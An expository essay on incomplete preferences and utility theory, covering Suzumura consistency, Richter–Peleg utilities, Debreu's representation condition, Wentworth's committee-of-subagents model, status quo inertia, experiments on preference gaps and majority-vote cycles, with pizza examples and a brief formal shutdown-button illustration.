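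Suzumura consistency excludes this case, because x, y, z and back to x is a cycle of "at least as good as" with two strict preferences in it. For a finite menu with no gaps, consistency is necessary and sufficient for a utility function to exist. If it holds, the procedure gives a numbering that respects every strict preference and every tie, and without gaps every pair is one or the other. Gorno and Monteiro prove that any preferences with a Richter–Peleg utility must be consistent, even if they have gaps.

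A consistent ranking can have both ties and gaps, and merging the ties may then settle some of the gaps. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, gives the example of a teacher who knows her students' marks only as ranges.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better than another at a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. Ann is better than Bob at maths and their English ranges overlap, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Bob and Carol are each better than the other at one subject, so the teacher ranks them as equal. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves that pair unranked.

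The procedure merges Bob and Carol, gives them both 0 and gives Ann 1. So it places Ann above Carol, although the teacher did not. Every other Richter–Peleg utility does the same, because Carol must have the same number as Bob. The numbers for pepperoni and mushroom, by contrast, could go either way. Bradley thinks the teacher may conclude that Ann is better than Carol but isn't rationally required to.

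Bradley proposes a choice rule that works much like merging. An agent should reject an option if it prefers something on the menu to that option, or to anything on the menu linked to that option by ties. If all three students are candidates for a prize, the teacher must pick Ann, because she prefers Ann to Bob and Bob is tied with Carol. If only Ann and Carol are candidates, the teacher may pick either. Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, this rule always leaves something to choose exactly when preferences are Suzumura consistent. A simpler rule, which rejects an option only if the agent prefers something else on the menu to it, needs only acyclic preferences to do the same. But it would let the teacher pick Carol but not Bob from all three, even though she ranks them equally.

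Some rankings fail Suzumura consistency only because the agent can't notice small differences. This may be true of the drinker who prefers tea to coffee but ranks cocoa equal to both. Bosi and colleagues describe Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes's representation of such preferences, in which the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first option's number is more than 1 higher. Tea at 1.5, cocoa at 0.75 and coffee at 0 would fit the drinker. No numbers can represent x ≻ y ≻ z with x and z tied in this way, because x's number would be more than 2 above z's and the agent would therefore prefer x to z.

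Gorno and Monteiro acknowledge that their theorem generally doesn't cover complete preferences with this kind of threshold. But that exclusion depends on recording the close pairs as ties, and the small-improvement test would classify them as gaps. For example, improving cocoa from 0.75 to 0.8 would still leave the drinker with no preference between cocoa and coffee. If an observer records these pairs as gaps, the cycle of "at least as good as" disappears, and Scott and Suppes's numbers are a Richter–Peleg utility. So the problem comes partly from calling the agent "indifferent" between any two options it can't separate.

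### The triple that rules out a utility function

A full utility function has to give equal numbers to both options in an unranked pair, because a higher number for either would mean the agent preferred it. This is sometimes possible, as it is on a menu of just the four pizzas. The last column of the table is then a full utility function, since the agent prefers one pizza to another exactly when its number is higher.

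Giving the same number to options with a preferential gap between them stops working when the menu includes money. The agent prefers mushroom plus ten cents to mushroom alone, so these need different numbers. But it has a preferential gap between pepperoni and each of them, so pepperoni would need the same number as both, which is impossible.

Wentworth and David Lorell describe the general obstacle in *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 sequel to the earlier essay. They call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if, for some options A, B and C, the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B. In their example, two people have to agree on a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two.

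Such a triple rules out a utility function. C would need the same number as A and as B, so A and B would have equal numbers. But the agent prefers B to A, so B's number must be higher.

Conversely, if strict preferences are transitive and there is no such triple, every finite menu has a utility function. Here x ≈ y means that the agent prefers neither x to y nor y to x, whether because of a tie or a gap.

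1. If A ≈ C and C ≈ B, then A ≈ B, since otherwise the three would form the forbidden triple. So ≈ sorts the options into groups. The agent has no preference between two options in the same group, and a strict preference between any two from different groups.
2. All the preferences between two groups go the same way. Suppose x ≻ y, and x′ is in the same group as x. The agent must rank x′ and y. If it had y ≻ x′, then x ≻ y ≻ x′ and transitivity would give x ≻ x′, which is impossible within a group. So x′ ≻ y. The same reasoning works if another member of y's group replaces y.
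3. The groups are therefore strictly ranked without cycles, and topological sorting numbers them. Giving each option its group's number produces a utility function.

Step 2 fails without transitivity. Gorno and Monteiro give an example where a ≻ b, b ≻ c, and a and c are unranked. These preferences are acyclic, and they contain no forbidden triple because only one pair is unranked. Assigning 2, 1 and 0 to a, b and c gives a Richter–Peleg utility. But a full utility function would have to give a and c the same number and put b strictly between them, which is impossible. In the proof, a and c form a group, and b is below one member and above the other.

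Wentworth and Lorell give essentially the same proof but mention only acyclicity. This example can't arise in *Why Subagents?*, because Wentworth draws preferences as arrows and counts B as preferred to A whenever a path of arrows leads from A to B. This makes preferences transitive by definition, which is convenient for drawing a diagram but is a substantive assumption about an agent whose preferences were recorded one pair at a time.

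An agent with a gap between two options has no utility function on a large enough menu. When the menu includes a slightly improved version of one option that leaves the gap open, the improved version and the two original options form the triple. If an agent lacks some preferences but there is no triple, the missing preferences are either ties or gaps that would show up only on a larger menu.

Wentworth and Lorell allow a utility maximiser to refuse swaps between equal options. They suggest thinking of it as needing some small gain before it trades, like a dealer whose buying price is slightly below his selling price. That fits the pizza agent if one cent is enough to make it swap, but not if it would turn down ten cents and still wants money. (They also use the triple to argue that such an agent has reason to change its preferences, which is a separate claim.)

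The triple also limits how well a single Richter–Peleg utility can describe an agent's choices. The agent has no preference between A and C, or between B and C, so both options are acceptable on each of these two-option menus. If the acceptable options always had the joint highest number, C would again need the same number as both A and B. Gorno and Monteiro show that, for transitive preferences with a Richter–Peleg utility, one can choose the numbers so that exactly the acceptable options on any one menu get the highest number, but may need different numbers for another menu.

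They also show that, for any single option, some numbering puts it at the top of every menu on which it is acceptable. With finitely many options and no ties, the way to do this is to first remove every other option the agent doesn't prefer to it, then the option itself, and then the rest.

### Infinite menus

With infinitely many options, there may be no worst option for the procedure to start from. For example, someone who would always rather owe less money has no worst debt, because a larger debt is always possible.

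This is easy to get round if the options are countable, meaning that they can all go in a single list x₁, x₂, x₃, and so on. Merge any ties as before. If the strict preferences aren't transitive, add every preference that follows from a chain of others, which can't create a cycle where there was none. Then define

u(x) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ, adding over every n for which x ≻ xₙ.

An option gets 1/2 for being better than the first option on the list, 1/4 for being better than the second, and so on, so no total can exceed 1. If x ≻ y, then x is better than y and than everything y is better than, so u(x) > u(y). With the pizzas listed as plain, pepperoni, mushroom and both, their utilities are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 7/8.

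Gorno and Monteiro confirm that Suzumura consistency alone guarantees a Richter–Peleg utility on a countable set. If the strict preferences are transitive and there is no forbidden triple, the formula gives a full utility function, because any two options with no preference between them have the same options below them.

On an uncountable set, a preference without cycles may have no utility function. For example, a buyer might rank cars by safety and consider comfort only to break exact ties, where each quality can take any value from 0 to 1. This ranking is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. It is complete and transitive, and it has no ties between different combinations. Gorno and Monteiro give a short proof that no real-valued utility function represents it.

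Suppose there were such a function u. For each level of safety t, the buyer prefers the comfortable car (t, 1) to the uncomfortable one (t, 0), so there is an interval between u(t, 0) and u(t, 1). If t′ is a higher level of safety, the buyer prefers even the uncomfortable car (t′, 0) to (t, 1), so the interval for t′ lies entirely above the one for t. Each interval contains a fraction, and since the intervals don't overlap, these fractions are all different. There would then be a different fraction for each of the uncountably many levels of safety, which is impossible because there are only countably many fractions, so u cannot exist.

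This proof uses only two levels of comfort, so measuring comfort more coarsely wouldn't make a utility function possible, but measuring safety more coarsely would. If safety came in steps of 0.001, adding comfort to 2,000 times safety would give a utility function, because each step up in safety would add 2 and comfort can never add more than 1.

The economist Gerard Debreu found the condition that separates these cases. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) states it in terms of a subset Z of the options. Whenever the agent prefers x to y, Z must contain an option z such that x is at least as good as z and z is at least as good as y. A complete and transitive ranking has a utility function exactly when some countable Z has this property.

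The condition is sufficient because Z can be used to build a utility function. Let z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on be the members of Z. An option's utility is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ for every zₙ that it is at least as good as, plus another 2⁻ⁿ for every zₙ that it is strictly better than. Suppose x ≻ y, with zₙ between them. Every member of Z adds at least as much to x's utility as to y's, and zₙ adds more, because either x is strictly better than zₙ and y isn't, or x is equal to zₙ and y is worse.

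For the car buyer, any option between (t, 1) and (t, 0) must have safety t, so Z would need a separate member for every level of safety and couldn't be countable. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) notes that the condition always holds on a countable set, because Z can be the whole set.

Debreu also showed that continuity is enough to guarantee a utility function in ordinary spaces such as the plane. Continuity means, roughly, that if an agent prefers x to y, it should still prefer anything close enough to x to anything close enough to y. The car buyer's preferences are not continuous. He prefers (t, 1) to (t, 0), but if the second car is even slightly safer, he prefers that one. Numbering each car by its safety alone would never reverse his preferences, but it would leave out those between equally safe cars, which depend on comfort. *Continuous Representations of Preferences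 by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) calls a function of this kind an "almost representation".

Gorno and Monteiro extend Debreu's condition to incomplete preferences. They replace single options with sets of options that have no strict preferences inside them. Roughly, a countable family of disjoint sets of this kind must separate every strictly ranked pair. A Richter–Peleg utility can exist even when the original preferences have no such family, so the exact condition is that the preferences fit inside a larger ranking that has one.

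One of Gorno and Monteiro's applications concerns a ranking that has no cycles but also no Richter–Peleg utility. It compares infinite sequences of welfare levels, with one level for each generation. One sequence is better than another if, perhaps after rearranging the levels of finitely many generations, it leaves no generation worse off and at least one better off. Basu and Mitra showed in 2003 that no numerical measure of social welfare can rise whenever some generation gains and none loses, and also stay the same when the levels of finitely many generations are rearranged. Gorno and Monteiro point out that such a measure would be a Richter–Peleg utility for this ranking, so the impossibility is equivalent to the ranking failing their condition. Cases like this matter for theories about ideal agents and infinite futures, but not for someone working from a record of actual choices, since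 any such record is finite.

### The comparison with a vector field

Wentworth used a comparison from physics to answer the worry that every system can be described as having a utility function, which would make the description uninformative. In a conservative vector field, such as a static electric field, the energy needed to move a charge between two points doesn't depend on the route, so the total around any closed loop is zero. Most vector fields aren't conservative. Wentworth said that if an agent's local preferences form a vector field, then a utility function summarises them if and only if the field is conservative.

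Suppose an agent holds x kilos of rice and y kilos of beans. A field F = (P, Q) gives the weights the agent puts on a little more rice and a little more beans. The agent accepts a small trade that changes its holdings by dx and dy when P dx + Q dy is positive. If the field is conservative, it is the gradient of some function u. The agent then accepts small trades exactly when they increase u, so u is its utility function.

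But the converse is false, because only the sign of P dx + Q dy affects which trades the agent accepts. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number, even one that varies from place to place, doesn't change its decisions. So the field only has to be a positive multiple of a gradient for the agent to have a ranking.

For example, the field (y, 2x), where x and y are positive, isn't conservative, because a conservative field (P, Q) must have ∂Q/∂x = ∂P/∂y, and here these are 2 and 1. But dividing it by xy gives (1/x, 2/y), which is the gradient of ln x + 2 ln y. The agent accepts a small trade exactly when it increases ln x + 2 ln y, so this is a utility function for the agent.

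The comparison fails because a loop can have a nonzero total without being a cycle of preferences, in which the agent would accept every step. Suppose the agent starts with one kilo each of rice and beans, moves to two kilos of rice, then to two of beans as well, then back to one of rice, and finally back to one of beans. The field contributes 1, 4, −2 and −2 on the four legs, for a total of 1. But the agent would refuse the last two, since each just takes food away. The field (−y, x) does produce cycles of preferences if the quantities can be negative, because an agent that follows it accepts every small step anticlockwise around the origin and ends up where it began.

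Wentworth's condition is correct in one important case, where the weights are prices in money. Suppose the agent will pay up to y dollars a kilo for a little more rice and up to 2x for a little more beans, will sell at the same prices, and doesn't change these prices as its money runs down. On the same loop, it pays $1 for rice and $4 for beans, then sells the rice for $2 and the beans for $2. It ends up with the food it started with and a dollar less. A trader could offer slightly better prices, so that the agent strictly preferred every step, and still profit.

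The difference is that this agent also ranks amounts of money, so its field has three components, (y, 2x, 1). With three goods, a smooth field F can be a positive multiple of a gradient only if F · (∇ × F) = 0, where ∇ × F is the curl. Here the curl is (0, 0, 1) and the product is 1, so the agent has no utility function. For any field (P, Q, 1) in which P and Q don't depend on money, the product is ∂Q/∂x − ∂P/∂y, which is zero everywhere exactly when the prices satisfy the equation for a conservative field.

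## Representing unranked options by a committee that must agree unanimously

No utility function fits the pizza agent once its options include money, because it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, even for an extra ten cents. To describe the agent another way, an analyst first has to decide how to interpret its lack of preference between the two pizzas.

A gap between two pizzas could be read in three ways, which predict different trades. The agent may have an undiscovered preference for mushroom, which enough observation would reveal. Or it may be free to pick either pizza. The researcher Sami Petersen, who reads gaps this way, points out that if such an agent picks one pizza today, nobody can infer that it prefers that pizza, since it might pick the other tomorrow. Or the agent may be disposed to keep whatever it has.

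| What the gap means | Holds pepperoni, offered mushroom | Holds mushroom, offered pepperoni |
|---|---|---|
| An undiscovered preference for mushroom | Always swaps | Never swaps |
| Freedom to pick either | May swap or decline | May swap or decline |
| A disposition to keep what it has | Never swaps | Never swaps |

An agent's disposition to keep what it has doesn't settle every choice. If its plate is empty, it needs some other way to choose between pepperoni and mushroom.

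### A committee for the pizzas

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth treats a gap in an agent's preferences as a disposition to keep what it has, which leads him to model the agent as a committee. Suppose the committee has two members, and each assigns a number to every pizza.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 3 |
| Both toppings | 4 | 4 |

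The committee accepts a swap only if no member loses by it and at least one gains. Both members get more utility from any other pizza than from plain, so the committee accepts all three swaps away from plain. It also trades pepperoni or mushroom for the pizza with both toppings. The first member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom because their utility would fall from 3 to 2, and the other member vetoes the reverse swap. The committee therefore accepts the same five swaps as the agent and declines the same seven.

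The committee can also reproduce the small-improvement test. Suppose each member values a dollar at 1. Mushroom plus ten cents is worth 2.1 to the pepperoni member, which is still less than 3, so that member still vetoes the switch. With a full dollar added, the pepperoni member is indifferent and the mushroom member gains, so the committee accepts. The gap therefore survives any improvement of less than a dollar. Without money, only the order of each member's numbers mattered, but now their sizes determine how large an improvement closes the gap.

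### Why there is always a committee

Wentworth states that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences. For a finite menu, this follows from two results about orderings. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every transitive strict ranking has a completion, meaning a complete ranking that keeps all of its strict preferences. In 1941, Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller showed that the original ranking consists of exactly the strict preferences that all its completions share.

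The finite case has a short proof. Assume that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that any tied options have been merged.

1. If x ≻ y, every completion ranks x above y, by definition.
2. If there is a gap between x and y, some completion ranks x above y. To build it, number the options from the bottom. Start with all the options that the agent doesn't prefer to x, leaving x itself until last, and then number the rest. The agent doesn't prefer y to x, so y gets its number before x and ends up lower.
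3. This order never puts a preferred option too low. Suppose b is in the first batch and b ≻ c. If c were in the second batch, the agent would prefer c to x, and transitivity would give b ≻ x. But then b would not be in the first batch. So c is in the first batch too, and topological sorting can number it before b.
4. Swapping x and y in step 2 gives a completion that ranks y above x. The completions therefore disagree about every gap and agree about every strict preference.

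A committee with one member for each completion has the same preferences as the agent. The proof needs, for each option, only one completion that ranks it as high as possible, so a committee choosing among n options never needs more than n members.

Conversely, a committee's accepted trades cannot form a cycle. Each accepted trade raises at least one member's utility and lowers no one's, so the members' total utility rises. The trades are also transitive, because if no member loses by moving from z to y or from y to x, no member loses by moving straight from z to x.

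Acyclicity alone doesn't guarantee that a committee can represent an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent has a ≻ b and b ≻ c but leaves a and c unranked. Any committee that trades c for b and b for a must also trade c for a, which this agent declines to do. Wentworth's diagrams avoid the problem because they define preferences as transitive, but someone who has only watched the agent trade would have to check this case by offering the agent a when it holds c.

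Ties cause a similar problem. Bradley's teacher ranks Ann above Bob, ranks Bob and Carol as equal, and leaves Ann and Carol unranked. Every committee member would have to give Bob and Carol the same number. No member could put Bob above Ann, and at least one would have to put Ann above Bob. The same would then hold for Ann and Carol, so the committee would rank Ann above Carol, which the teacher doesn't. The teacher's ranking is Suzumura consistent, which is enough for a Richter–Peleg utility but not for a committee.

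Bosi and colleagues remove the need for transitivity by letting each utility function cover only some of the options, which amounts to letting committee members abstain. If an agent has the preferences a ≻ b and b ≻ c but doesn't rank a against c, one member could rank a above b and abstain on c, while another ranks b above c and abstains on a. No member compares a with c, so that pair stays unranked. But three such members, each ranking one pair, could also produce the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a. Allowing abstentions therefore lets a committee represent more preferences, but no longer guarantees that they are acyclic.

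### How many members it needs

The order dimension of a set of preferences is the size of the smallest committee that can represent it, which is the smallest number of complete rankings that all agree on exactly those preferences. A complete ranking has dimension 1, and the preferences over the four pizzas have dimension 2.

An agent's preferences can have many gaps but a low dimension. An agent with no preferences among ten options has 45 gaps but needs only two committee members. One ranks the options in any order and the other ranks them in reverse, so they disagree about every pair.

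Some preferences need a committee of three. Suppose a menu has three pizzas with one topping (pepperoni, mushroom or olive) and three with two. The agent prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and one more, so it has a gap between the pepperoni pizza and the mushroom-and-olive pizza. Some member must rank the pepperoni pizza higher, or nobody would veto swapping it for the mushroom-and-olive pizza. For the same reason, some member must rank the mushroom pizza above the pepperoni-and-olive pizza, and some member must rank the olive pizza above the pepperoni-and-mushroom pizza.

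No member can rank more than one topping above the other two combined. A member that ranks pepperoni above mushroom and olive must also rank pepperoni above mushroom alone, because it can't rank a pizza below one with fewer of the same toppings. If it also ranked mushroom above pepperoni and olive, it would have to rank mushroom above pepperoni alone, which is a contradiction. So the committee needs at least three members, one for each topping. Three are enough if each has a different favourite topping and gives 3 points for it and 1 for any other.

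| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member | Olive member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Olives | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni and mushroom | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Pepperoni and olives | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Mushroom and olives | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Similarly, for any larger number k of toppings, a menu of the k single-topping pizzas and the k pizzas that each leave out one topping needs k members. Hiraguchi proved in 1951 that a menu of n options, where n is at least 4, never needs more than n/2 members, rounded down, so no other menu of 2k options needs more than k.

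Finding the smallest committee can still be hard. There are fast methods for checking whether two members are enough. Two members must disagree about every gap, so one member's choices fix the other's, and the check is whether someone can pick a direction for each gap so that the directions are transitive. But Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that deciding whether three members are enough is NP-complete, and the same is true for any larger fixed number. Nobody knows a method for these cases that is fast on every large menu, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. An analyst can often settle for an upper bound. The committee never needs more members than the largest set of options with gaps between every two of them, so if no five options on a menu of a hundred are all mutually unranked, four members are enough.

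Even the smallest committee may not be unique. Petersen and Wentworth discussed an AI system with a shutdown button and three possible outcomes. Someone presses the button in p. Nobody presses it in u₁ or u₂, and the system gets more coins in u₁. The system prefers u₁ to u₂ and has a gap between p and each of them. Petersen used a theorem of Bradley's in which the committee includes every coherent completion. A completion may fill a gap with a tie, so there are five: p can come first, tie with u₁, come between u₁ and u₂, tie with u₂, or come last.

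Wentworth replied that the full set is larger than necessary, since the committee only has to reproduce the preferences. Two members are enough if both prefer u₁ to u₂, but one ranks p first and the other ranks it last. Wentworth's own sketch used a different pair, in which one member wants the button pressed and is indifferent between the unpressed outcomes, while the other ranks u₁ first, u₂ second and p last. This pair also accepts u₁ in exchange for u₂, because the first member doesn't lose and the second gains. An observer who sees only the system's choices can't tell which of these committees it has, or whether it has one at all.

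### Representations with many utilities

Economists had studied the same mathematics under the name "multi-utility representation". A set of utility functions represents an agent's preferences if x is at least as good as y exactly when every function gives x at least as high a number as y. Bosi and colleagues credit Vladimir Levin with introducing the idea in the 1980s.

If the committee can be any size, every transitive preference has such a representation, even on an infinite menu. Bosi and colleagues attribute this result to Özgür Evren and Efe Ok. One way to prove it is to create, for each option x, a member who gives 1 to everything at least as good as x and 0 to everything else. If y is at least as good as z, transitivity ensures that y satisfies every member that z satisfies. If y isn't at least as good as z, then z's member is satisfied with z but not with y, and vetoes replacing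 z with y. For the four pizzas this gives four members, two of whom are unnecessary. Of the remaining two, one wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other topping.

An infinite committee represents even the car buyer's preferences, which have no utility function. It seems odd, though, to need infinitely many members for someone who is never undecided.

The harder results are about committees whose members have continuous utility functions, meaning that a tiny change in an option never makes a member's utility jump. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, proves that preferences that are "not too incomplete" can be represented by a list of continuous or semicontinuous utilities. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, find that such representations exist under surprisingly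 weak conditions, except when the list must be finite.

Suppose the options form a continuum, such as quantities of rice and beans, and every option is ranked against some other. Bosi and colleagues prove that if a finite committee has continuous utility functions and every member gains from every accepted trade, the agent can't have any gaps. This is because there are normally trades, at the boundary between accepted and vetoed ones, on which one member exactly breaks even. A rule that requires every member to gain would reject these. The unanimity rule therefore has to let a member break even, as the pepperoni member does when someone adds a dollar to the mushroom pizza.

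### Keeping the status quo

A multi-utility representation shows which pairs of options an agent leaves unranked, but not what the agent does when choosing between them. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a default in a 1986 discussion paper, later published in a journal as *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002). He assumes that a person has a status quo and accepts an alternative only if the person prefers it to the status quo, and he calls this assumption inertia. Other economists and statisticians had already worked on incomplete preferences, but Bewley had found nobody who stated or defended this assumption.

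Bewley takes a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty, drops completeness and adds an inertia assumption. He proves that without completeness, a person prefers one gamble to another when the first has the higher expected value under every probability distribution in some set. He argues only that a rational person can satisfy inertia, not that rationality requires it. Someone planning his whole life in advance could just as rationally choose a plan that he doesn't rank against his starting position.

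It is hard to say what the status quo is for someone who plans ahead, and Bewley gives three versions. In the simplest, a person is offered an alternative to which he had given zero probability, such as an unexpected job, and his status quo is the plan he had before the offer came. In another version he foresees the offer, but it still counts as new when it arrives. Bewley proves that some undominated life plan takes up new alternatives only when every plan that ignores them would be dominated. In the loosest version, since nobody can plan for everything, a person makes rough plans and abandons them only when he judges this necessary for an improvement. Bewley thinks this is probably the version to use in practice. The pizza agent avoids these complications because it always holds a particular pizza.

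Inertia also prevents haphazard choices between unranked options from creating a money pump. Someone who might swap either way could trade the egg plus a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Under inertia he makes neither trade.

Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok studied the status quo through people's choices. In *Rational choice with status quo bias*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2005) derive two nested models that allow people to favour what they already have, with the standard theory as a special case. In *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2013) treat what a person owns as a constraint on what she will choose. She maximises utility within that constraint, which naturally leads her to favour the status quo.

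A separate utility function of this kind could settle choices that the committee model leaves open. Suppose the agent has plain pizza and can swap it for either pepperoni or mushroom. Both members approve either swap, so the unanimity rule doesn't determine which one the agent makes. The members' vetoes could rule out some options, and the additional utility function could choose among the rest.

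*Status quo bias in decision making* reports a series of experiments in which people stuck disproportionately with what they had, and finds a substantial bias of the same kind in faculty members' choices of health plans and retirement programmes. This isn't enough to show that they had gaps in their preferences, since someone who keeps the same health plan for years may never have looked at the others.

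Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu (2017), in *Limited attention and status quo bias*, discuss the finding that status quo bias is more common when people have more options, which seems to count against the committee as a model of people. With a fixed committee, the bias should be less common when there are more options. Adding pizzas to the menu can't create a veto against those already there, but it might add a pizza that every member approves. Dean and colleagues explain the finding by assuming that the status quo also affects which options people pay attention to.

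### Whether the members are real

Going beyond the theorem, Wentworth suggested that it gives a theoretical basis for the idea that people contain many subagents with competing wants, which negotiate over what the person does. He also said he would bet that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several optimisers.

A reader of the essay objected that theories of this kind are supposed to make a substantial claim about the mind, and that saying a mind has incomplete but acyclic preferences seems to claim much less. The reader also worried that a description is uninformative if it fits every system, which is the concern behind the comparison with a vector field.

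Wentworth replied that ruling out cycles is already a serious constraint, and counting supports him. With four options there are twelve possible swaps and 4,096 ways to accept or decline them, of which only 543 contain no cycle. With ten options, only about three in a billion are free of cycles. A system that never trades in circles is therefore unusual among all possible systems, but this describes only its behaviour.

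Wentworth's reply about what is inside the system appeals to evolution. If a system really consists of utility functions with vetoes, a mutation that alters one of the functions produces another committee, which also can't trade in circles. A system with some other design avoids trading in circles only if its behaviour happens to match a committee's, and he expects most small changes to break the match. He therefore conjectures that committee-like behaviour generally won't evolve without a committee-like architecture.

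Altering a member's utilities can never create a cycle, but other designs can be fragile. Suppose the pizza agent is a table with a yes or no for each of the twelve swaps. Changing one answer creates a cycle in five of the twelve cases, when the agent starts to accept the reverse of a swap it already accepts. This is a serious risk if there are many mutations.

But other designs are just as safe. A system could have a single utility function and a list of forbidden swaps. For the pizzas, it could assign 0, 1, 2 and 3 to plain, pepperoni, mushroom and both, and forbid swapping pepperoni for mushroom. It would then trade exactly like the pizza agent. Every trade it accepts raises the same number, so no change to the numbers or the list could make it trade in a circle. If a mutation also forbade swapping plain for both toppings, the system would still swap plain for pepperoni and then pepperoni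 for both. Its preferences would no longer be transitive, so it would not match any committee, but it would still lose nothing. A single utility function with no list is equally safe, and it can collect gains that a committee would lose through vetoes. The conjecture would need a further reason why evolution should favour several utility functions over one with exceptions.

Sometimes the committee members are plainly just a way of describing the preferences. *Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences induced by set-valued risk measures* (Munari, 2020) studies a ranking of financial positions in which x is at least as good as y if every injection of capital that would make y acceptable would also make x acceptable. Suppose a position is acceptable if it owes neither dollars nor euros. An empty account and an account with one extra dollar and a debt of one euro are then unranked,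 because the account in debt needs a euro but could spare its dollar. Each committee member is a pair of prices for the two currencies, and ranks accounts by the cost of making them acceptable at those prices. The account with the extra dollar ranks higher than the empty one if dollars cost more than euros, and lower if they cost less.

In a partnership where every partner has a veto, the committee members are real people, and an observer can ask them what they want. The theorem doesn't settle whether a brain or a trained neural network contains subagents that play the same role. Wentworth has since written that the real test will be empirical, such as checking whether subagents turn up in neural networks or bacteria, and that more theory is probably needed before anyone knows what to look for.

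### Whether people have gaps

Most experiments on choice make people pick one of two options, which hides any gaps in their preferences. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people say that they didn't know. The 639 participants in the main online experiment compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb three days later. For example, one gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants compared 25 gambles with each of two fixed ones. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two equally, or answer that they didn't know their ranking. In another part of the experiment, they faced the same 50 comparisons but had to pick a gamble each time.

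It is hard to pay people for saying "I don't know" without influencing the answer. If the experimenter then tosses a coin to choose for them, someone who likes randomness may say it too often. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn from their rankings, ignoring any comparison they said they couldn't make, and then choose between two other gambles on their behalf. Participants therefore had a reason to report their clear preferences and not to guess when they had none.

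About 39 percent of participants reported at least one gap, but gaps made up only about 3 percent of answers. Participants who reported any gaps averaged 3.3 in 50 comparisons, and the most anyone reported was 17.

People seemed to distinguish gaps from ties. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93 percent called it a tie and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. Ties were more common between similar gambles, while gaps were more common between gambles with very different payoffs. We would expect this pattern from a committee, since its members have more to disagree about when gambles differ a lot.

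Nielsen and Rigotti also tested a prediction about any committee whose members all like money. If a gamble p is unranked against r, some member likes p at least as much as r. If another gamble always pays more than p, that member prefers it to r, so the committee can't prefer r to it. When participants had reported p and r as unranked and expressed a strict preference between r and such a better gamble, 87 percent of those preferences matched the prediction. For gambles that paid less than p, the figure was 78 percent.

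The gaps came more from tastes than from uncertainty about the chance of a verb. Of the participants who were unsure of this chance, 43 percent reported a gap, compared with 36 percent of those who were sure. When participants knew the exact probability, 37 percent still reported a gap. Harder comparisons had a much larger effect. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs or wrote them as complicated sums, 76 percent of 200 new participants reported a gap at least once.

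Forcing people to choose made their answers less consistent. Violations of transitivity rose from 1.7 percent among strict preferences to 4.0 percent among forced choices. When participants had earlier stated a strict preference, they chose the less preferred gamble 14 percent of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps in people's preferences that they aren't aware of, which would mean that 98 percent of participants have incomplete preferences. They acknowledge that random variation in choice could also produce reversals.

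The 98 percent figure is weak evidence for hidden gaps. When one gamble paid more than the other whatever the word turned out to be, participants ranked it higher only 89 percent of the time, so many of the reversals could be careless mistakes. If participants had an independent 14 percent chance of error on each of their roughly 45 strict preferences, only about one in a thousand would avoid a reversal. The comparisons with the most reversals were also those where the most people reported gaps, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two fixed gambles. This is stronger evidence, but difficult questions could produce both honest uncertainty and mistakes.

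Earlier experiments give very different figures, depending on how researchers looked for gaps. In experiments from the 1980s that Nielsen and Rigotti review, about 10 percent of people showed indecision. In a 2015 experiment by Cubitt and colleagues, 87 percent used an "unsure" option at least once. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues offered people a choice of headsets, 35 percent paid a small cost to put off the decision.

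These results don't establish which reading of a gap is right for people. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants didn't own either gamble, so they had no status quo to keep, and "I don't know" could mean an undiscovered preference, a willingness to take either gamble, or a refusal to swap. An experimenter could test this by giving half the participants one gamble and half the other, then offering everyone a few cents to swap. If people have the kind of gap that Wentworth's committee model predicts, both groups will decline.

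## Committees with other voting rules

A unanimous committee can't trade in circles, because any member who would lose by a trade can veto it. Most real committees count votes instead, and they can trade in circles even if every member has a consistent ranking.

### Majority voting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* introduces the problem with three people who rank three options, an example that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century.

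| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The committee votes by majority, so its preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

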